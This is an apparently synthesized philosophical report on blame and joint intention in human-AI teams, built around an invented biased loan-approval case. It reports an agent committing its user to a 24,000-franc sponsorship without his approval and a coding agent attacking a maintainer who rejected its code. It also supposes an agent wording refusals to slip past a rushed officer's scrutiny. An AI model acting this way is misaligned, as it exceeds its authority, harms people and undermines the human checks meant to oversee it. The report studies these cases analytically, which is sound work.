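# Moral Responsibility in Mixed Teams of Humans and AI Agents

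## What it takes to be blameworthy, and who is involved in a mixed team

Moral responsibility in mixed teams concerns who deserves blame when people and AI systems work together and someone is harmed. A mixed team consists of at least one human and at least one AI system working on a common task. Banks, insurers and employers use such teams to approve loans, settle claims and sift job applications. Two older bodies of theory are relevant to these teams. One covers the responsibility of individuals, nearly always adult humans, and the other covers what people do in groups and what groups do in their own right. Philosophers developed much of both before an AI system could plausibly count as a teammate.

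The AI system in a mixed team usually has a developer, a deployer and an operator. The developer designs and trains it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into use and sets the conditions of that use. The operator is the person who works with it, instructs it or signs off its output. A single firm can be both developer and deployer, and the people in these roles often never meet.

### The loan team

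The running example is an invented case whose outline comes from the opening scenario of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In that scenario, an audit finds that a bank's "AI-assisted" lending team has been turning away qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists that she followed the workflow. The vendor argues that the model only recommended outcomes. The bank's compliance unit cannot find any single act that caused the harm.

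This report adds the following details to that scenario. An AI agent drafts a decision on every application and a loan officer signs it. The bank's manager requires 60 files an hour, which leaves one minute for each. The developer knew from its own tests that the agent wrongly rejects applicants from one protected group more often than other applicants, and disclosed this only in an appendix to the documentation. The team rejects 200 qualified applicants, whose files take the officer a total of three hours and twenty minutes at the required pace. The example leaves open whether anyone at the bank read the appendix, because that matters a good deal to who is blameworthy.

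### What "responsible" can mean

*A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses them to find the sources of disputes about it. Four senses of the word are enough to discuss the loan team.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a mechanic who says that a faulty gasket was responsible for a breakdown. The mechanic is only naming a cause. Causal responsibility doesn't require a mind, and it isn't enough to make a person blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but whether they are to blame is still open. The AI agent is plainly among the causes of the two hundred refusals, along with the officer's signature and the manager's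 quota, and we can accept this without blaming anyone or anything.

Responsibility can also mean having a duty, which philosophers call forward-looking responsibility. A ship's captain is responsible for the ship's safety before it leaves harbour, in the sense that looking after it is the captain's job. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) explain in *Artificial agents* that once the time to meet an obligation has passed, the person who had it becomes a candidate for praise or blame, depending on whether they met it. A captain who loses a ship is only a candidate for blame, and may not deserve any.

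Liability concerns who must pay or make amends. Suppose that John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. It is hard to blame him, since he could have avoided all risk of this only by staying out of the shop, but most people think he owes Jane something. Courts that apply strict liability go further and hold people liable for certain harms they could not have prevented. A bank might therefore have to compensate the refused applicants even if nobody at the bank deserved blame. Someone can also deserve blame without being legally liable, if they behave badly in a way that no statute covers.

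The remaining sense is blameworthiness: being fit to be blamed for a particular act or outcome. In what follows, "responsible" without qualification means this.

Philosophers disagree about what blame is. Many follow P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" starts from the emotions with which people respond to the good or ill will that others show them. An accidental injury hurts as much as the same injury done out of contempt, but normally only the contemptuous one provokes full resentment. On this approach, to be blameworthy is roughly to be a fitting target of resentment. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart had treated blame as a tool to use wherever it will improve future behaviour. R. Jay Wallace objected that this leaves out the attitude central to blame, which is directed at a particular person for a past wrong. Also, if only the effects count, it could sometimes be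 right to blame a person known to be innocent. The disagreement matters for machines because a developer can change a system's future behaviour by retraining it, without anyone resenting the system.

### Three conditions for blame

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list three conditions for an agent to be blameworthy. They report wide agreement that all three are necessary, but much disagreement about how to understand each one.

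A blameworthy agent must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks contrast this with a minimal agent, which has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also respond to moral considerations. Following Fischer and Ravizza, they divide this capacity into the ability to recognize moral reasons and the ability to act on them. A person who saw that a refusal was unfair, but could never be moved to act by such an insight, would have only the first ability. Fischer and Ravizza require an intelligible pattern of sensitivity to reasons, including moral ones, but not a perfect response to them. Most authors, though not all, class autonomous machines as minimal agents.

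The agent must also have had causal control, which in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's usage means having performed the act or caused the outcome. In organisations, this is often hard to check. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, since each failing might have been harmless without the others.

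Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The problem makes it hard to tell who should answer for what, but it does not mean that nobody should. A responsibility gap would be stranger, because blame for what an artificial agent did would be fitting even though no human could rightly be blamed.

Finally, the agent must have known what they were doing, or at least should have known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems blameless, at least if the mistake was not his own fault. On the most demanding version of the condition, John would have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and that he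 could do something else.

Philosophers disagree about all four. Some think John must have foreseen the specific kind of injury Mary suffered, while others think it is enough that he foresaw harm to somebody. Likewise, the bank officer may be blameworthy only if she realised that the drafts were unfair to this particular group, or it may be enough that she realised she would sign some unjust refusals if she spent only a minute on each file. Philosophers also disagree about whether the person must have the knowledge in mind at the time. A babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, which counts against the view that they must.

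### What defeats blame

Someone who has apparently done wrong can still escape blame, and the way they escape it makes a difference.

A person with a justification did nothing wrong. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's example, someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because their own mother needs urgent care, which is the weightier obligation. A person with an excuse did something normally wrong, but some feature of the situation removes the blame. Dizziness, coercion and faultless ignorance are the standard examples. An exemption depends on the agent rather than the situation. Small children are exempt because they do not yet have enough moral control, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks put psychopaths in the same category.

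Gary Watson supplied the terms "excuse" and "exemption" for a contrast he found in Strawson. Other people can still demand proper regard from someone with an excuse, and can blame that person next time. They cannot reasonably make that demand of someone who is exempt. Strawson thought that people take up an "objective" attitude to such agents, as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". He was writing about human beings, but people also train AI agents.

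In the loan case, a manager who defends the quota by saying that applicants were waiting months for an answer offers a justification. The officer who protests that nobody can check a file in a minute offers an excuse. An AI agent that cannot respond to moral reasons is exempt from blame, so it needs neither. The humans' pleas may still fail, because the quota might be indefensible and ignorance is not an excuse when it is the person's own fault.

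### The drunk driver and the unread appendix

Almost everyone blames a drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian, even if the driver was too drunk to see the danger or react to it. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) explains why philosophers find this case awkward. Many of them tie blame to the capacity to perceive moral reasons and act on them, which the driver had lost by the time of the crash.

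The usual solution is to trace the blame back to an earlier time. The driver was sober earlier in the evening and could have left the car keys at home, and so had indirect control over what happened later. Blame is direct when the agent meets the conditions for blame at the time of the act, and indirect when it derives from something earlier for which the agent was already to blame.

Ignorance works the same way. Suppose that John did not know what the button did because he had thrown away, unread, the booklet that the fitness centre gave him when it hired him, or because he had ignored a sign above the button reading "Caution: activates treadmill". Holly Smith would call either one a benighting act, an act or omission by which people cause their own ignorance. Similarly, a manager in the loan case who received the appendix and never opened it may be indirectly to blame for refusals that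 the manager knew nothing about, provided that reading it was part of the job. The developer, by contrast, had the test results and so was not ignorant.

Michael Zimmerman argued that tracing leads to a regress. John is to blame for throwing the booklet away only if he met the knowledge condition at the time, which means realising that it was wrong and that it might leave him ignorant of something important. If he did not realise this, any blame must come from an earlier act, which has to pass the same test. Unless the chain ends in a wrong that he did knowingly, he is not to blame for anything along it. Few people throw away manuals with this awareness, so the argument, if sound, would rule out much everyday blame. Its opponents deny that the awareness must be so explicit. They point out that if it had to be, people could avoid blame simply by not thinking about what they do.

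Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, raises the related worry that in many cases where tracing seems to apply, the person could not have met the knowledge condition at the earlier time. Philosophers must then give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose. This worry is strongest where the earlier act is far from the harm. A driver who drinks with the car parked outside can easily foresee the drive home, but a teenager who takes up drinking can hardly foresee a crash twenty years later. Leaving an appendix about a lending system unread is more like the driver's case, because anyone who receives the appendix can guess that it might describe lending errors.

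Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, raises an objection to tracing that applies even to the nearby cases. Canada's Criminal Code contains a provision that lets the fault of getting extremely drunk replace the guilty mind that a crime normally requires. Tiffany argues that this violates the principle that the guilty mind and the act must occur at the same time, and that the same reasons count against tracing in morality. If Tiffany is right, the driver may still deserve blame for getting drunk before a drive, but not for the death. Likewise, the manager might deserve blame for neglecting the appendix, but not for the two hundred refusals. The dispute over tracing therefore affects what a person is to blame for, as well as whether they are to blame.

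### Three ways in which "we" can be responsible

All of this concerns one agent at a time. When members of a team say "we are responsible", they may be making any of three claims.

When members of a group say "we are to blame," they may mean that each of them is. If three clerks each falsify a file, "we" refers to the three clerks individually, and each is to blame for the file they falsified. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject accepts collective responsibility in this additive sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005).

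They may mean that they are to blame together for something that none of them is to blame for alone. *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (Björnsson 2019) gives the example of fifteen children who are playing on air mattresses at a beach when the wind turns and carries them out to sea. Three adults are present, each the parent of one of the children, and each can swim out and save one child. Any two of them could drag a lifeboat to the water and pick up all fifteen. But all three are closet racists who would refuse to help rescue the other twelve, so each saves only their own child.

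Björnsson argues that no adult is individually to blame for failing to save all the children, or even for failing to help do so, because the other two would have refused and nobody can launch the boat alone. Each may deserve blame for callousness, but not for either of those failures. Together, the three could easily have saved all the children but didn't care enough about them to do it, so Björnsson concludes that they are collectively to blame.

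The obvious objection is that only moral agents can have obligations, and three strangers on a beach do not form an agent with its own beliefs and aims. Björnsson responds by grounding the group's obligation and blame in moral demands on its individual members. This response assumes that each adult is a moral agent who understands what is happening. It is much less clear what to say about a pair in which a human signs what an AI system drafts.

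Or the members may mean that the group itself is to blame, as people do when they blame a bank and not just its staff. This claim requires a group agent, which is an organised group whose decision procedure gives it judgements and aims that can differ from those of its members. Of the three claims, this is the most contested. H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, and R. S. Downie argued that collectives make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. David Cooper defended the claim. He pointed out that people do blame clubs and nations, and that these survive changes in membership, so statements about them do not reduce to statements about any fixed set of people.

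The loan officer's "we" could have any of these meanings, and it is unclear whether it includes only her and the AI agent, the whole bank, or the developer too. Is there a group here that can itself be responsible for the two hundred refusals, and can an AI system belong to it? How is blame divided among the developer that hid its test results, the manager who set the quota, the officer who signed and the agent that wrote the drafts?

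## Joint intention: can a person and an AI system intend something together?

Two strangers walking side by side down a crowded pavement constantly adjust their pace and path to avoid colliding with each other, but they are not walking together. The example is Margaret Gilbert's, and Bratman asks in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* what would turn such strangers into companions. The usual answer is a joint (or shared) intention, which makes several agents' behaviour one activity done together rather than parallel acts.

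The loan officer and the AI agent adjust to each other too. She signs what it drafts, and we can suppose it revises any draft she sends back. If they also have a joint intention, the two hundred refusals may be something they did together, and she may be responsible for more than signing them. Otherwise, the agent is closer to a tool for filling in forms.

### Bratman's conditions

Bratman starts with how one person uses plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month needs a ticket there, can ignore tickets to Paris, and can decide later how to travel from the airport. A traveller who still planned to go but never bought the ticket could be criticised as irrational. Bratman thinks this capacity for planning, given the right social content, is enough for acting together.

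Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, sets out the conditions from Bratman's 2014 book one by one. With J standing for the joint activity, they are roughly these:

1. Intention: each of us intends that we J by way of both our intentions, with each responding to the other and with detailed plans that fit together.
2. Belief: each believes that we will J if both intentions persist, and that each intention depends on the other to persist.
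3. Interdependence: the intentions really do depend on each other in this way.
4. Common knowledge: all of this is out in the open between us.
5. Mutual responsiveness: the shared intention leads to our J-ing because each of us responds to the other in ways that serve the joint activity.

On Bratman's account, the first four conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, and the fifth covers acting on it. He does not claim that they are necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. A mixed team that fails to meet one of these conditions could therefore still share an intention, but showing that it does would require a different argument.

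### The loan officer and the agent

The officer can easily intend that she and the agent decide the day's applications. It is harder to say whether the agent can intend anything. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes how such a system breaks an instruction into subgoals, chooses tools, checks the results and keeps going over many steps. This is a lot like what the plan does for the traveller to Boston. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the agent has intentions. A person who forms an intention settles on a course and stops looking at incompatible options, even if one of them would have been better. A chatbot uses methods from reinforcement learning to pick approximately the best output, and it isn't clear that this commits it to any particular outcome.

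Doubt about joint intention seems stronger for a chatbot that answers a single question than for an agent that writes itself a plan, stores it and works through it for an hour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act. An agent might do well on representations but badly on dispositions, for instance if it represented a bank's lending rules accurately but stopped following them whenever an application was oddly worded.

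Even an agent that intends to draft decisions may not intend that *we*, the agent and the officer, decide the applications. Ludwig imagines four neighbours whose windows open onto one courtyard. Each is practising the national anthem for an audition, knows that the other three practise at six, and plans to sing along with them. None knows that the others have the same plan. They end up singing at the same time, but they don't sing together intentionally. An agent whose instructions cover only the drafts is further from a joint intention than these neighbours, because nothing in its task refers to the officer. A developer could change this by telling the agent what the officer checks and that the job is finished only when she is satisfied.

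The phrase "by way of both our intentions" excludes someone who gets a companion to Boston by locking them in a car boot. It would also exclude an agent that had learned to word its refusals so that a hurried officer approves them with little scrutiny, because the agent would be bypassing her judgement, even if the two seemed to work together smoothly.

The loan team does worst on interdependence. Bratman says this can arise because the trip would be no fun alone, because neither person could manage without the other, or because they have exchanged promises. The officer depends on the agent, since she could not get through sixty files an hour without it. But the agent will go on drafting until the bank switches it off, even if she stops reading, stops caring or goes home. This also weakens the team's case on the belief condition, since anyone who believed the dependence was mutual would be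 wrong. A developer could build an agent that pauses when the officer shows no sign of opening the files, and the dependence would then be mutual, at least in function.

Ludwig doubts that a shared intention requires the conditions on belief, interdependence and common knowledge. People in a desperate situation may have little confidence that the others will persist, and their intentions may not depend on each other. If they still succeed in the way they all intended, it seems odd to deny that they did it together. If Ludwig is right, the agent's indifference to whether the officer carries on does not rule out a shared intention.

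Yao denies that current AI systems can take part in genuine common knowledge. That is plausible if common knowledge requires each party to know that the other knows, and so on without end. However, Bratman requires only that evidence make the relevant facts largely accessible to each participant. The agent's instructions and messages contain evidence of what the officer is trying to do, and she can see what it is working on. The agent's bias against one group is hidden from her, but people can share an intention without knowing each other's prejudices.

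There is some reason for caution about whether language-model agents meet the condition of mutual responsiveness, although it looks like the easiest one for them to meet. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave agents different appetites for risk and paired them in a repeated joint decision task that earlier researchers had run with people. Like the people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices, but they showed little sign of reciprocal adjustment, where each gives way because the other has. These pairs contained no humans, so the result may not apply to the loan team. It does show that agreement between two partners is poor evidence that each was responding to the other.

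*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between coordinating and intending to coordinate. When a list showed an agent that another agent had written an entry in a shared store, the first agent read the entry in 213 of 215 simulated worlds, and in 280 of 286 in a second implementation. The agents succeeded jointly only through this store. Much of this depended on a routine workflow instruction that does not read as an invitation to collaborate. Without it, three quarters of the agents running on GPT-6 Astra never wrote down their intermediate result after finding the store empty. The study concludes that its measure does not establish any intention to coordinate, so these agents are in much the same position as the strangers on the pavement. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found agents still unreliable at tasks that require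 them to deliberate and pool what each of them knows, partly because they exchanged too little information.

The human may be the less responsive partner in the loan team. An officer with one minute per file has little time to respond to the agent, and if she signs every draft, the agent has no corrections to respond to.

Yao concludes that agentic systems behave much as a cooperating partner would, creating a "functional illusion" of shared activity that leads users to trust them more and check them less. The warning about users is fair, but calling the shared activity an illusion assumes that functioning like a partner is not enough. Bratman characterises shared intention largely by its function, which is to coordinate what people do and give them a framework for bargaining and planning. His account is more than a description of behaviour because it includes rational norms. If you and I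 are going to Boston together and I knowingly leave you stuck with luggage you can't carry, I am irrational by the standard of my own intention. If an AI agent drafts two contradictory decisions, we can say that it has malfunctioned. Those who think it can share an intention need to show that it has also been irrational, or that the difference between malfunction and irrationality doesn't matter.

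### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert's account centres on what people owe each other when they act together, which none of Bratman's conditions mentions. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) argues that people share an intention when they have a joint commitment to intend something "as a body", meaning roughly that their combined behaviour should resemble that of a single agent with the intention. She tests accounts of shared intention against three criteria: obligation, concurrence and disjunction.

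*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) illustrates the same points with Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him for stopping, but a bystander does not. Under the obligation criterion, José owes it to Marta to carry on. This obligation need not be moral. Two burglars owe it to each other in this sense to do their parts in the burglary, even though morality requires both of them to abandon it.

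Concurrence means that José needs Marta's agreement to leave, unless they understood from the start that either could stop at will.

Disjunction is more surprising because it allows two people to have a collective goal that neither of them personally has. Marta might secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up, while José plans to complain about his knee for the same reason. On Gilbert's view, getting to the bank is still their collective goal.

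This last point seems to strengthen the case that an AI agent can share an intention. If a shared intention is not made up of matching personal intentions, then showing that the agent has no intentions of its own does not show that it can't share one. But this support is limited, because Marta and José are both capable of intending to reach the bank, even though neither does. They also created their commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, which Gilbert describes as a broadly psychological process. So even if the agent needs no matching intention, it still needs to be able to commit itself.

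In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) rejects a disjunctive view of acting together. He argues that if Marta and José both intend to stop walking, those intentions explain why their walk will break down, and a "collective goal" that neither intends cannot explain how they coordinate. Only whatever they owe each other because of their agreement remains. If he is right, the disjunctive view does not help the AI agent, because obligation is the part the agent has most trouble with.

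Could the agent owe the officer anything? A promise means little if the party making it cannot keep it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) proposes identifying such promises by checking what an agent says it will do against the tools it has and its ability to act after the conversation turn ends, schedule future actions, remember anything across sessions or create obligations for third parties. An agent that tells the officer it will watch for similar files tomorrow, but keeps no memory overnight, has made an empty commitment. The bank could fix this by giving the agent a memory that lasts between sessions.

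Engineers are also working on something close to Gilbert's concurrence. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that when several people share a chat with an agent, whether someone can release the agent from a promise should depend on their standing rather than their rank. It also argues that the agent can track this in its own ledger. If the agent had promised the officer to hold a file, the manager could not cancel that promise by seniority alone.

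An AI agent can keep accurate records of promises, but so can a database, which has no obligations to anyone. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, argue that a system without subjective experience would only mimic commitment, because it lacks the inner affirmation in a human promise. Their argument may overstate the role of feeling in Gilbert's account, which focuses on what the parties have the standing to demand of each other.

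Gilbert's explanation of that standing raises a more direct difficulty. She says that Marta can make demands of José because the two of them together determined what each ought to do. The bank could easily program the agent to display "You signed this file without opening it", but it is doubtful that the agent had any part in setting the terms that the officer broke. Gilbert does allow that one member of a group, such as a manager, can make decisions that commit the others, if they have openly expressed their readiness for this. The officer arguably did so when she took the job, but the deployer merely configured the agent to comply. Any rebuke on the officer's screen is therefore more naturally the bank's.

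If joint intention requires obligation, an AI agent probably can't share an intention with a person. Bratman denies that it does. He imagines admirers of Ayn Rand who play in a string quartet while insisting that they owe each other nothing. They mesh their parts and respond to each other's playing, so it is hard to deny that they are playing together. Bratman's view seems stronger on this point. If so, an AI agent's inability to owe anything or rebuke anyone doesn't exclude it from joint intention.

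### Searle's we-intention

John Searle held that the collective element of a joint intention is in each individual's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example in which people in a park run to a shelter because it starts to rain. In another version, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Searle held that each dancer has a "we-intention", an attitude of the form "we are doing this", which cannot be reduced to "I am doing this" plus beliefs about the others. Raimo Tuomela's later work on the we-mode, or thinking as a member of a group, is similar in some ways.

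A person can have a we-intention even if nobody else does. Someone who thinks they are helping to push a stalled car has one even if the other person is only leaning on the car to stretch, or is a hallucination. The loan officer can therefore have a we-intention about the files whatever the agent is. Searle thought that mental states were biological phenomena, like digestion, so for him the agent could not have a we-intention too. The officer's intention would be collective in form, but nobody would share it.

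### Between tool use and partnership

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby think it is a mistake to choose between full joint action and mere tool use. They reject Searle's biological requirement. They also reject Donald Davidson's view that acting intentionally requires a large, coherent web of beliefs, because young children and some animals seem to take part in joint action without one. Strasser's earlier *From tools to social agents* (2020) likewise proposes minimal conditions of agency and coordination for artificial partners, so the two sides of a joint action need not meet the same conditions.

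Strasser and Wilby distinguish rationality about means from rationality about ends. Two cooks whose work fits together perfectly are not truly collaborating on a hollandaise sauce if one of them is cooking at gunpoint, because that cook doesn't intend the end. An artificial system may be better than any human at choosing means, but its designer or user supplies the goal, and the system cannot reconsider it. Strasser and Wilby suggest treating such a system as fully rational about means but not at all rational about ends.

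Recent agents blur this division. Yao describes a user who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. In another case, an operator gave a coding agent broad freedom to contribute to projects and write a blog. After a maintainer rejected its code, the agent reportedly published a personal attack on him. In a sense, both agents were choosing means to a goal that a human had set, but when a goal is that loose, the choice of means determines most of what happens. Likewise, the bank sets the goal of deciding applications, but patterns that the agent learned in training determine who gets a loan.

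Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, extend the idea of an in-between category to conversations with language models. Schmidt and Loidolt divide up the territory more finely, by asking whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether humans have fully anticipated what it might do. The result is four kinds of interaction:

| Kind | Shared goal | Machine's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
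| Coordination | No; each takes account of the other, as when a robot vacuum cleaner keeps clear of the cat | Humans may anticipate all or part of it |
| Collaboration | Yes, and the human defines it | Humans anticipate the full range |
| Cooperation | Yes, and the human defines it | Humans do not anticipate the full range |
| Social partnership | Can take any of the forms above | Not the test; each partner must be conscious and an end in itself |

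The loan agent belongs under cooperation, since it learned much of its behaviour from data. Schmidt and Loidolt count this as joint action in a weak sense, in which "intention" means only tending towards something. They reserve the word "team" for conscious partners, so they would not yet call a mixed group of humans and AI agents a team. Their table of kinds does not settle whether that restriction is right. They argue for it by claiming that most accounts of joint action, including Gilbert's and Searle's, presuppose conscious experience, though they acknowledge Bratman's as an exception.

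### The missing other

In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney give a different argument for excluding AI, based on reasons. They follow Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally can say why they are doing so without observing themselves. In joint work, this knowledge may be spread among the participants. A sailor hauling on a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan but can defer to the captain, who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it is not conscious and so is not an "other" who can give and receive reasons.

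A refused applicant may ask the loan officer why. If a colleague had drafted the decision, the officer could pass the question on. She can also ask the agent and will get a fluent explanation, but Zhang and Varshney would call it a simulation of giving reasons.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) replies that humans and machines can have collective intentionality without shared consciousness if they have aligned goals, complement each other's abilities and interact in a stable way. On this view, checking whether each component is conscious is a category mistake, because collective intentionality depends on how the whole system works.

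The reply excludes the loan team. The article's standard of goal alignment requires the AI to operate consistently in line with ethical norms, and an agent that rejects qualified applicants from a protected group does not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to assign blame, because human gangs can intend things together without following ethical norms. The loan team would meet a looser standard, but that would show only that its parts function well as a unit. It would still be unclear whether the officer and the agent share an intention.

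The objection from reasons also matters in practice, whether or not the agent is conscious. If the agent's explanations do not reflect what produced its drafts, the officer cannot learn from those explanations why she is refusing people. That affects what she knows, and therefore what she can be blamed for.

### From joint intention to joint blame

Suppose two human officers agree to keep the protected group out, and one works days and the other nights. The day officer seems blameworthy for the night refusals as well as her own, even though she never handles those files. Similarly, Yao explains that American tort law can hold people liable for harm if they act under a common design, or if they give substantial help or encouragement to someone else's breach of duty.

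Bratman's account suggests two reasons for blaming the day officer. The first is that she intends that the two of them exclude the group, partly through her colleague's work, so the night refusals are part of what she is aiming at. The second is interdependence, which Bratman uses to explain how anyone can intend a joint act. If my partner will persist only as long as I do, then I have some control over whether we succeed. The day officer's persistence helps keep her colleague going, which gives her a causal role in the night refusals.

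In a second version of the case, the AI agent takes the night officer's place. The day officer has noticed that its drafts exclude the group, and she is glad. The content of her intention can stay the same, since she still wants the two of them to keep these applicants out. Most authors believe that the AI agent is not a moral agent, but that doesn't excuse her. Strasser and Wilby point out that even among humans, the participant who makes the fatal mistake is not always the one morally responsible for it, as when a parent and a child act together.

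However, the interdependence may be gone if the agent runs every night on the manager's schedule, whatever the day officer wants, because her intention then does nothing to sustain its work. She has a vicious aim and is to blame for the refusals she signs, but she has no causal control over the other refusals. A human accomplice who relied on her would have given her that control. She also has it if she can stop or redirect the agent, or if the bank uses her approvals to retrain the agent, since retraining makes each signature increase the chance of similar refusals.

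So joint intention can still support joint blame when one partner is not a moral agent, but only if the human has real influence over what that partner does. That influence may be enough to explain the blame without a joint intention. Someone who sets a dog on a neighbour is to blame for the bite because they used the dog, whether or not they and the dog shared an intention. This simpler explanation fits a manager who deploys an AI agent to exclude people. It fits the officer less well, because she mostly follows the agent's drafts rather than directing it.

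The officer in the original example has no such aim. At most, she and the agent share the goal of getting through the day's applications, which does not include refusing qualified people. Even with a full joint intention, she would be to blame for the two hundred refusals only if she knew, or should have known, that working this way would produce them. She also cannot defend herself by saying she owed it to the team to keep up. On Gilbert's account, José may owe it to Marta to keep walking even when neither of them should be on the walk.

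## We-mode reasoning: acting as a member of the group

Two officers in the bank's lending unit can do the same work for the same purpose but think about it differently. One asks "What should I do?", while the other asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela called these the I-mode and the we-mode. The distinction matters for the loan team because Tuomela thought people acting in the we-mode can form a group that is responsible for what it does, and because engineers can program something very like we-mode reasoning into a machine.

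### The marks of the we-mode

Tuomela's *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* describes the I-mode as thinking and acting as a private person, and the we-mode as thinking and acting as a member of a group. The three features of the we-mode are a group reason, collectivity and collective commitment.

If a club plans to paint its clubhouse, the plan gives a member a group reason to help, even if he has no private wish to see it painted. Such reasons come from the group's ethos, Tuomela's word for its central goals, views, norms and practices. The members have collectively accepted the ethos, but they need not all privately agree with it. A loan officer may think her bank's policy is too cautious about self-employed applicants and still accept it whenever she decides on an application.

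Collectivity means that the members succeed or fail together. If a we-mode group's goal is to build a bridge, there is only one goal, and once it is satisfied for one member it is satisfied for all. In the I-mode, each person has their own goal of building a bridge with the others, and these goals happen to match.

Collective commitment requires more than one member, and it binds the members to each other and to the group's ethos. A member normally needs the group's permission to drop out, much as José needs Marta's on Gilbert's account.

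People can also adopt a group's goal as a private goal, which Tuomela calls the pro-group I-mode. From the outside, this often looks the same as the we-mode. Hakli (2016), in *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning*, gives the example of people building a tower of bricks. One thinks "we intend to build a tower, so I will place my brick", another thinks "I intend to help with the tower, so I will place my brick", and both do the same thing. Miller (2023), in *Joint actions*, doubts that Tuomela can distinguish the pro-group I-mode from the we-mode, and argues that if he can't, the whole contrast between the we-mode and the I-mode is in question. Tuomela held that the pro-group I-mode and the we-mode sometimes lead to different choices, and he used the game Hi-Lo to show it.

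### Hi-Lo

Two partners each choose High or Low without communicating. The table gives your payoff first and your partner's second.

| | Partner chooses High | Partner chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The loan officer and the AI agent could face a game of Hi-Lo with two queues of files. Each would have to start on one queue, and they could finish files only by working on the same one. The High queue would hold twice as many files as the other.

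People find this game easy and choose High, but it is surprisingly hard to justify that choice with standard game theory. In the theory, each player looks for the best reply to whatever the other might do. You get 2 if you both choose High, 1 if you both choose Low, and nothing if your choices differ, so your best reply is to match your partner. But your partner's best reply depends on your choice in the same way. High–High and Low–Low are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Low–Low is worse for both players, but a player who switched to High alone would get nothing.

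Estimating how likely your partner is to choose High doesn't solve the problem. If *p* is that probability, High is worth 2*p* to you on average and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better whenever *p* is more than one third. But a partner who reasons the same way will choose High only if they think the probability that you will is more than one third, and neither of you can work out the other's probability by best-reply reasoning.

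Caring about the team doesn't help either, because the partners' interests already coincide. Replacing each payoff with the team's total (4, 2 or 0) leaves the same two equilibria. Someone in the pro-group I-mode, who wants only what is best for the team, still concludes that they should choose High if their partner chooses High and Low if their partner chooses Low.

A we-mode reasoner starts with the combinations of choices:

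1. We intend to do what is best for the group.
2. High–High is better for the group than any other combination.
3. So I will do my part in High–High, which is to choose High.

The economist Michael Bacharach called this team reasoning. In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010) argue that Bacharach's mathematical results support Tuomela's claim that the we-mode does not reduce to the I-mode. In the Hi-Lo game, High–High is the only equilibrium if both players are certain to reason as a team, but Low–Low is also an equilibrium if they reason as individuals, even if each means well.

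Ludwig objects that the individuals can solve the game too. If each knows that both want what is best for the team, and there is only one best outcome, then each knows what to do. Tuomela replies that people who choose independently can never be quite sure of each other, whereas in the we-mode the group chooses. This is not fully convincing, because a member of a group can also wonder whether the others are thinking as members. But the dispute makes little difference to what a machine can do, because choosing High takes no special group attitude if Ludwig is right, and a three-step argument that a programmer can write down if Tuomela is.

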